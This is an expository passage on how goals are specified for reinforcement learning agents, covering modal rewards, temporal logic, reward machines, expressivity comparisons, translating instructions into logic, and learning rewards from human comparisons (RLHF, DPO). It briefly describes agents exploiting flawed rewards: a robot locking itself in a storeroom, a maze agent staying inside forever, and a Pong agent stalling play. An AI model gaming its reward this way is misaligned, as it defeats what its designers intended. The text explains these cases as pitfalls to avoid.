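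They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state overcomes it. Adding memory does let a Markov reward make the right policy optimal here, but the goal also violates independence, which memory can't fix. Under the same penalty, a certain return of 0 scores 0, a certain return of 1 scores 1, and an even gamble between the two scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the gamble ranks below its own worst outcome. No reward can reproduce such a ranking, and it is doubtful that anyone should want one to, since a person with this goal would pay to avoid a free lottery ticket. A concave utility of the total expresses caution without ranking a gamble below its worst outcome.

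### Keeping options open

The third theorem concerns instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot can obey this without ever going back, so its actions alone don't show whether it has obeyed. Philosophers call facts about what could or must happen "modal". Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities.

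Suppose a robot can go through a door into a storeroom. In one house the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The instruction permits going through in the first house and forbids it in the second. The state and action are the same in both houses, so an ordinary reward must treat the step the same way in both. The theorem generalises this. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the modal reward does, because the designer can work out what is possible there and write the result into the reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward never really depended on the environment.

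The theorem has a two-line proof, and its significance depends on how much the designer knows. Skalse and Abate argue that listing every state from which the robot can return would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people set tasks in environments they don't understand. Their objection is reasonable for a robot sold to thousands of households, but it matters less if the robot can observe the relevant facts. For example, if the state records whether the door locks, the same reward works in both houses.

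People usually want the robot to be able to return because somebody might need it. The designer can include that need in the task, for example with a 1% chance at each step that someone calls the robot back and a penalty of 100 if it can't come. Being trapped then reduces the reward by an average of 1 per step, and the reward depends only on what happens. But the designer has to think of the calls that matter, and people want to keep options open partly because doing so also covers needs nobody has thought of. Skalse and Abate give the related example of an agent trained in a simulator. Telling it to avoid states from which danger is close, as well as danger itself, leaves a margin for errors in the simulation.

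They also sketch a way for an agent to learn such goals without a map. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do on a side task, such as getting back to the start, and the main reward depends on that estimate. To keep the agent away from danger, the designer sets a side task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtracts the side task's best achievable value from the main reward. If the agent could enter the unsafe state only once, the penalty would be 1 at one step away, 0.24 at five steps and 0.04 at ten. The agent has to learn these values without acting on them, because acting on them would lead it into the unsafe state. Q-learning can do this because it estimates the value of the best behaviour for one task while the agent does something else.

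For the instruction about returning, Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the main reward by a number that is 0 when the start is out of reach and rises towards 1 as returning gets easier. This is safe only if the main reward is never negative. A robot that loses 1 at every step until it finishes a job could stop its losses by locking itself in the storeroom, where each −1 becomes 0. Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying would avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate have not implemented the method, and they point out that an agent that mostly does what its main task rewards may rarely visit the places where it would learn whether it can get back.

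## Rules, automata and programs as goal languages

A designer wants an office robot to fetch the coffee, then go to the office, and never step on the plants. A Markov reward on the robot's position can't express this, because arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. The robot needs some memory in its state. The designer could work out by hand what it has to remember, or write a rule in a formal goal language, from which software can derive the memory.

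The three languages below all start from yes-or-no facts about each step. In this example, the facts are "coffee", "office" and "plant", each true when the robot is at that place. A labelling function determines which facts hold in each state.

### A formula, a machine and a program

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used for checking that systems behave correctly, combines such facts with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators for time:

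- Eventually φ, written ◇φ, is true if φ holds now or at some later step.
- Always φ, written □φ, is true if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ until ψ is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.

The coffee task is then

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\text{plant}.$$

The value of a policy is the probability that the history it produces makes the formula true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write some standard control problems as short formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is □up, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is ◇□up.

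Writing the formula forces a decision that the English leaves open. Under □¬plant, a robot that delivers the coffee and treads on a plant an hour later has failed. If the designer cares about the plants only during the delivery, the formula is

$$\neg\text{plant} \;\text{ until }\; \big(\text{coffee} \wedge (\neg\text{plant} \;\text{ until }\; \text{office})\big).$$

A reward machine states this second version as a small automaton. It has a finite set of states, a start state, and rules that give the next state and the reward for each combination of facts. *Reward Machines* uses nearly the same task, with decorations instead of plants:

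| Machine state | Robot reaches | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Plant | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Anywhere else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Plant | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Anywhere else | u₁ | 0 |

Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a successful delivery.

In Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, a goal is a short program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score. Each program has preferences, which describe what counts, and scoring rules. It can also have set-up instructions and conditions that end the game. In simplified notation modelled on theirs, the coffee task becomes:

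```
(preference delivery
  (then (once (at coffee))
        (once (at office))))
(terminal (or (on plant) (>= (count delivery) 1)))
(scoring (count delivery))
```

To reward every cup instead of only the first, the designer deletes the condition that ends the game after one delivery.

Davidson and colleagues developed their language from goals that people invented. They showed volunteers a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, asked them to make up single-player games, and translated the 98 games into programs by hand. Of the 126 structures in these programs, the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and half appeared only once. A model that recombined the parts also produced new games, and ratings from 100 people showed no significant difference between the volunteers' games and the generated games most like them. This is good evidence that programs can describe playful goals.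 But the volunteers had to invent games with scores, so the study doesn't show that goals in general come with scores. Robot engineers use similar programs. *InterEvolve* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that handle objects, divides a reward program into stages, each with its own reward code, completion condition and optional memory.

### Pairing the machine with the world

The reward machine's output isn't Markov in the robot's position, but it is Markov in the pair ⟨s, u⟩, where s is the state of the world and u is the state of the machine. If L gives the facts that hold for a step and δ gives the machine's next state, the pairs change according to

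$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The pairs of environment state and machine state form an ordinary MDP. A building with 100 cells gives 200 pairs in which the task is unfinished, and the robot can learn to turn left in a corridor before it has the coffee and right afterwards. Every policy on the pairs has the same expected discounted return in this MDP as in the original task with the machine attached, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work unchanged.

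An agent that can inspect the machine can also learn faster. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee and earns nothing. The table shows that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁, so the robot can update its estimates for both machine states from one experience.

### Goals that no finite run can settle

The coffee machine ends the run at the office, but "eventually" and "always" refer to infinite histories. If the robot hasn't reached the office after a million steps, it may still get there on the next one, so no finite run can refute "eventually office". No finite run can confirm "always avoid the plants" either. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute the pendulum's goal, ◇□up, since a pendulum that is up may fall and one that is down may rise.

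Discounted rewards can favor the wrong policy when the goal is to eventually keep a pendulum upright forever. Suppose each upright step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. One policy has the pendulum upright from the start but drops it for good after 20 steps, for a return of 8.8. Another takes ten steps to raise it and then keeps it up forever, for a return of 3.5. Only the second policy achieves the goal. With γ = 0.96, the second policy has a higher return than the first, but a lower return than a policy that drops the pendulum after 30 steps. For every γ below 1, some failing policy has a higher return than the successful one.

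Average reward per step handles this case correctly, since the first policy averages 0 and the second averages 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses average reward for omega-regular goals, a class that includes every LTL formula. Another approach translates the formula into an automaton for endless histories and rewards the agent for visiting certain states again and again. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), researchers found counterexamples to an early version from 2014. Later versions fixed the error, but they match the formula only as their settings approach a limit that can't be reached.

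But a formula isn't always a better guide than a reward. Suppose one robot has a 1/1000 chance of stepping on a plant at each time step, and another has a 1/10 chance. Over an endless run, both are certain to step on one, so □¬plant ("never step on a plant") gives both a value of 0, while a robot that never takes the risk gets 1. With a penalty of 1 for the first plant and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the three robots get about −0.09, −0.92 and 0. Most owners would prefer this ranking, which also places the first robot above the second.

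### What an agent can learn from finite data

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. PAC learnable means that an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ above zero. It must do so in every finite environment, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

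The counterexample uses two buildings that look the same to a robot standing in a lobby with two buttons. In one building, each press of button 1 has probability p of moving the robot permanently to the office, and each press of button 2 has the same probability of dropping it permanently into a pit. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. The best policy for each building is certain to reach the office eventually, because it can keep pressing the right button. But if p is one in a billion, a million presses have only a 0.1% chance of revealing which button is which. The robot will almost certainly have to guess, and if it commits to the wrong button, it is certain to end up in the pit.

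With a discount of 0.99, pressing the right button forever is worth only about 0.0000001, so a wrong guess loses almost no value. A deadline has the same effect, so "reach the office within 50 steps" is a learnable goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* extends the positive result beyond LTL to goals whose value can be computed to any desired accuracy from a long enough beginning of the history. Discounted return is one such goal. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all rewards after the first 917 steps add less than 0.01 in total.

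The negative result rules out guarantees that hold in every possible environment, but learning may still work in an ordinary office. If the designer knows that p is at least 1%, for example, 459 presses give at least a 99% chance of seeing something happen. Yang and colleagues list such assumptions as one way to avoid the problem. The designer can also accept an estimate whose margin of error may be too wide to be useful, or switch to a variant of LTL with discounting. Average reward also lacks guarantees without assumptions about the environment.

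*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed to learn goals that combine recurrence, such as endlessly returning to a charger, with a constraint. The bounds assume a simulator in which the learner can try any action from any state, and the paper leaves omega-regular goals in general to future work.

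### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may randomise but depend only on the current state. The paper shows whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

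Among the more practical formalisms, five are incomparable, since each can express some ranking that none of the other four can. Simple examples show some of their limits:

| Formalism | Value of a policy | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with the machine's memory | No risk to plants first, all other levels of risk tied |
| Temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | Three cups above two above one, when nothing is random |
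| Average reward | Long-run average per step | A good first hour above a bad one, when the rest is identical |
| Non-linear function of expected return | f(expected return), for any function f | Rock, paper and scissors equally often, above every other mixture |
| Regularised reward | Expected return minus a penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its choices | Two flower beds of different colours above two of the same colour |

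Reward machines are limited over endless histories because discounted return changes continuously with the policy. A tiny change to a policy can only change its return by a tiny amount, but it can drop the probability of "always avoid the plants" from 1 to 0 by adding any risk at each step. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express everything LTL can over finite histories.

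A non-linear function of expected return can express "succeed at least half the time" by giving 1 to every policy with a success probability of 0.5 or more and 0 to the rest. Even a formalism that assigns an arbitrary number to each whole history can't do this, because if success gets a higher number than failure, succeeding 60% of the time must rank above succeeding 50%.

Some of the results depend on definitions that allow goals no designer would write. For example, applying an arbitrary function to the return before averaging is as expressive as valuing each whole history separately. If γ = 0.1 and each kind of step earns a different whole-number reward from 0 to 8, the digits of the return record the entire history. A return of 3.141… means the steps earned 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on, so the function can decode the history and give it any value. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that restricting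 such functions could change the results.

The most expressive formalism is a direct ranking of policies, which can express everything by definition. Subramani and colleagues suspect, with good reason, that the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy are intractable to optimise in general, but they don't prove it. With a Markov reward, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so an algorithm can improve a policy one state at a time. An arbitrary ranking has no such structure. In the grid with 20 cells and four actions, knowing one policy's rank doesn't help to rank the other trillion, so the only general method is to try them all. Multi-objective rewards can come close to the top of the hierarchy, but the construction uses a separate reward for every possible transition, or 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 for that grid.

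### One goal in two languages

Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists distinguish syntax from semantics. A reward function is a form, and its meaning is the preference over policies that it produces. Two forms can have much the same meaning but differ in how easy they are to use. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe similar behaviour, but the second is a better start for a plan because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

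The second coffee formula, the reward machine and the program also mean the same thing, as long as there is no discounting. The choice between them matters more for larger goals. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a grocery store's car park. If it had 100 spaces, a formula would need 100 short clauses such as "eventually space 1", and a program would need only a list and a loop. A reward machine would need a state for every set of spaces he might already have used, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. The formula and the program are far easier to write and check, but they don't make the learning problem smaller, because the agent's state must still record which spaces are left.

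Logic also makes goals easy to combine. A designer can join "run the marathon" and "don't get injured" with "and", while adding two rewards requires choosing how much each one counts. However, the combined formula is either true or false, so it can't express degrees of success.

Combining behaviours learned for separate goals does not always achieve all of those goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned two routes to a big cheese, one past a small blue cheese and the other past a small pink one. If the rat averages the routes, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan.

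Rewriting a goal can also change its meaning by accident, as adding points for captured pieces did in chess. If a marathon runner rewards herself each time she beats the previous day's time, with no matching penalty for getting slower, she earns the most reward by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again.

### Translating ordinary instructions

Few people can write temporal logic, and a formula can be grammatical but wrong. For example, ◇(coffee → ◇office) looks like the coffee task, but a robot that never moves satisfies it, because the robot isn't at the coffee machine on the first step and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

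English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that systems could already translate sentences such as "prop_1 until prop_2" almost perfectly, and the best one made no mistakes on their three new datasets. But when a system also had to connect phrases to things in a particular world, such as recognising that "the long chair" was the bench, the lowest error rates were between 40% and 54%.

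Those datasets used only 43 sentence patterns. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested models on 897 different formulas, many of them much more complex. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 31% of the translations wrong, and 52% when the sentences were instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. Errors increased mainly with the complexity of the formula and its automaton, and much less with sentence length. Some apparent errors came from bad English in the test. After people reviewed the sentences that every model had mistranslated and rewrote them where necessary, average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

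Newer models do better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, report these error rates:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Their small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands for a mobile robot | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Formulas of unfamiliar shapes | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

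The small translator runs on a Raspberry Pi. It chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, so its output is always a grammatical formula. The second row uses a different selection of the data from Bayat and colleagues, so comparing the two papers doesn't give an exact measure of progress. The rover's commands include blasting, and even at the lowest error rate about one command in 36 goes wrong.

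Bayat and colleagues guard against wrong formulas by using fixed rules to translate each one back into English, which the user must approve before the software computes a controller. This catches many mistakes, but perhaps not the subtlest. A user might approve "Eventually, if the robot is at the coffee machine, it eventually reaches the office" because it sounds fine, even though the robot can satisfy it without ever reaching the office, just by being away from the coffee machine at some point.

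Language models can also write reward machines, as in *ARM-FM* (2025). In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues had a model write a reward machine from scratch ten times for each of 12 short tasks. The machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of the 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, which is the safer kind of error because software can detect it.

A correct machine still depends on correct labels. In one of Parac and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. They used an expert's machine and took the labels from a vision-language model, which often misjudged from images whether the drawer and window were closed. Policies trained with perfect labels succeeded 97% of the time, while those trained by treating the model's labels as correct succeeded only 16% of the time. Keeping a probability for each machine state didn't help by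 itself (13%). Success rose to 53% only when the calculation of these probabilities also used the machine's structure and background knowledge about which facts can hold at each stage.

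## Specifying goals by comparisons

A person who can't state a goal as a formula, a machine or a program can often still tell which of two attempts comes closer to it. For example, it is hard to write a reward for a backflip, but easy to pick which of two clips of a simulated robot looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using only such comparisons. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train chatbots.

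### Why people compare instead of giving marks

People could instead score each clip out of ten, but they would have to apply the same scale to hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To test whether comparisons have an advantage even when consistency isn't a problem, they also used a computer to generate either scores or comparisons from the true reward. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

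Demonstrations are another alternative, but people can only demonstrate what they can do. For example, few people could control a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body well enough to demonstrate a backflip.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard method turns comparisons into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the total reward of attempt A, then

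$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

Two attempts with equal rewards each win half the time. An attempt wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. In much the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

A reward model, usually a neural network, predicts r. Training adjusts it to minimise the loss

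$$L(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln P(\text{winner beats loser}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

Suppose people compare three summaries of an article, A, B and C, ten times for each pair. If all rewards are 0, every prediction is 50% and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can fix r(C) at 0. The lowest average loss is 0.605, when r(A) = 1.17 and r(B) = 0.15.

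| Pair | People's choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 74% |
| B over C | 60% | 54% |
| A over C | 70% | 76% |

The majorities rank the summaries consistently, with A first and C last, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the choices exactly. It requires the odds to multiply as well. Odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C imply 6 to 1 for A over C, or 86%, but people chose A only 70% of the time. Chance could explain this mismatch with ten comparisons per pair, but not with ten thousand.

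In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves its policy on the current reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. Training refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

People have to keep supplying comparisons during training because the agent's behaviour changes, and a reward model fitted to early clumsy attempts may be wrong about later skilful ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play forever.

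Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From backflips to chatbots

Each clip in the 2017 experiments lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human answers nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 answers, the agents improved substantially on most of the games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. The agent playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

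The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so asking even fewer questions would not have saved much.

Human answers sometimes worked better than answers computed from the true reward. People judging clips of a four-legged robot called Ant were asked to prefer those in which it was standing upright, and this was a more useful hint than the task's own reward bonus for staying upright.

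Language models soon became the main application. The prompt x takes the place of the starting state, and the whole answer y counts as a single action. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of its answers, and finally train it to maximise

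$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, the model before this final stage. This penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate. Munos, Valko and colleagues (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023) credit ChatGPT with making the method popular in 2022. Comparisons now matter most for answers that no program can check.

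### The reward hypothesis as an assumption

Learning a reward from comparisons saves people from writing one, but it doesn't test whether a reward can express their goal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each answer is a noisy measurement of a reward that already exists. If no such reward exists, training still produces a reward, with a somewhat higher loss that people may not notice.

Many reward models also assume the Markov condition, as Subramani and colleagues noted. In the 2017 robotics tasks, the model scored each step from only the latest observation and action, so it could not have learned from any number of comparisons that a robot should fetch the coffee before going to the office. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a model that takes the whole history as input in such cases. Reward models for chatbots usually score the whole answer, so the restriction to a scalar reward is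 more serious for them.

The way the 2017 experiments recorded answers assumed part of the hypothesis, the completeness axiom. People could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or say that they could not compare them. The program left the second kind of answer out of the data. A person whose ranking had gaps would therefore have looked the same in the data as a person with a complete ranking who answered fewer questions.

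### When the winners go round in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the difference between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each of these results requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Going round the circle, the three differences should add up to 2.54. But for any rewards at all,

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

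If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that could predict 70% each time. The fitted rewards capture none of people's preferences among the three answers, although their choices are far from random.

If some pairs are missing, the reward model can predict the wrong winner. Suppose nobody compares C with A. The model can then fit the other two results exactly by putting A ahead of B by 0.85 and B ahead of C by 0.85. It therefore predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the formula can't fit people's preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which answers the training data contained.

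### How consistent people produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | A | B |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | A | B | C |

The first and third people prefer A to B, the second and third prefer B to C, and the first and second prefer C to A. So a randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same is true of B to C and of C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 1780s.

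However, such a group can't produce a cycle as strong as 70%. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so the three percentages add up to at most 200, while three 70s add up to 210. A cycle that strong means either that some people's own choices form a cycle or that different people compared different pairs.

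If the disagreement comes from differences between people, the developer can record who is asking, much like adding memory to the state. The reward model can then give each of the three people their own consistent ranking. But this doesn't help when one answer has to serve everybody, such as a summary on a public website. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, an essay on the reward hypothesis, raises the question of whether a scalar can represent people with different values, especially when a system has to decide that one person wants something more than another does. Pooling comparisons weights these wants unintentionally, because someone who answers twice as many questions counts twice as much, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

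### More detail, more disagreement

A reward model can only tell two answers apart if its internal representation does. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as that representation becomes richer. They compare the loss of a reward model with the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, and split the gap exactly into two parts:

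- The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as if they were the same.
- The agreement cost comes from preferences that no scalar can reproduce, even among the answers that the representation does tell apart.

They illustrate this with the 2/3 cycle. Let each answer have two yes-or-no features, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). A representation that contains only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it must predict 50% for that pair. A representation that contains both features distinguishes all three answers, but then the cycle appears and no scalar fits it. The gap is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it is all embedding loss in the first and all agreement cost in the second.

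Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on each part. As the representation becomes richer, the limit on the embedding loss falls and the limit on the agreement cost rises. In their experiments on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and people's choices between chatbot answers, the two parts moved in opposite directions as predicted, and the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

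When each richer representation contains the simpler ones, as the theory assumes, a reward model can ignore the extra detail and give the same rewards as before, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. The cycles explain why extra detail may stop lowering the total, but not why it would raise it. If the measured total does rise, something else must be contributing, such as imperfect fitting.

### Different rewards, the same comparisons

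Choices that fit one scalar reward perfectly may also fit others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data. Surprisingly, they find that people who make mistakes can reveal more about their reward than people who don't.

Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that is equally likely to end in a loss worth −1 or a win. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 1.1, but not if it is worth 0.9. As with the robot and the cup, the order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so comparisons of the outcomes without mistakes can't determine what the agent should do. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71% if it is worth 0.9. Several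 hundred answers would be enough to tell the difference.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. If people get one comparison in ten wrong however much is at stake, the frequencies don't indicate how much better the win is. It is safer to ask people to compare gambles, as in the construction of a utility.

The choice of clips also affects how much of the reward stays undetermined. If people compare every possible clip, including clips of different lengths, and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only whole runs from the start, their answers can't rule out an added hint of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the same in every starting state. This ambiguity is harmless because such a hint doesn't change the ranking of policies. But neither kind of comparison determines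 the reward of a step that can't occur. If the robot later moves to a building where that step is possible, the step's reward will be whatever the fitting program happened to produce.

Most systems compare clips of equal length, so adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and changes no comparison. But in a maze where the robot gets a reward of -1 per step until it escapes, adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the robot does best by staying inside forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by changing their tasks so that a run never ended early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often use tasks of fixed length.

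### Comparing results or comparing decisions

The usual formula assumes that people compare the reward collected during each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They doubt that people do this. One clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another a car swerving away from the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because its car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would prefer the second.

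Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how much worse each clip left the agent than the best possible behaviour would have. If nothing in the task is random and V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big].$$

A robot starts four steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the usual formula predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Using minus the regret in the Bradley–Terry formula instead gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

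When transitions are random, the full definition of regret excludes the effect of luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision and has positive regret.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Coins added small amounts and roadblocks deducted them. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

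| Model of people's choices | Average loss on new comparisons | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is e to the power of minus the loss. The regret model predicts people better, though neither model predicts them very well. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when they were learned from only about 18 to 90 comparisons. With a few hundred or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

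If anything, the test favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, the rewards learned using partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. But regret assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is easier with a van on a small grid than with a legal argument or a large computer program.

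*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare by regret but the software assumes they compare by partial return. The fitted "reward" for an action is then minus its regret, so it is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. This does little harm in the original environment, because the fitted reward is the true reward plus a hint with Φ = V\*, so policies rank as before. In a new environment, V\* would be different, and the old hint could lead the agent towards the route that used to be best.

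The distinction matters less for chatbots. Two complete answers to one prompt start from the same point, and both end the task. Knox and colleagues show that the two models then agree if nothing else is random. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the main method for training language models on preferences follows from either assumption. It also pursues an idea from the earlier study, that training people or changing the interface could lead them to compare clips in the way the software assumes.

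### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. That policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

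$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which is hard to compute, cancels. This leaves a prediction of people's choices written entirely in terms of the policy, so training can minimise the usual loss by adjusting the policy directly.

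For example, let β = 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 53%. To predict 80%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million. In a 200-word answer, a change of 7% per word is enough, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

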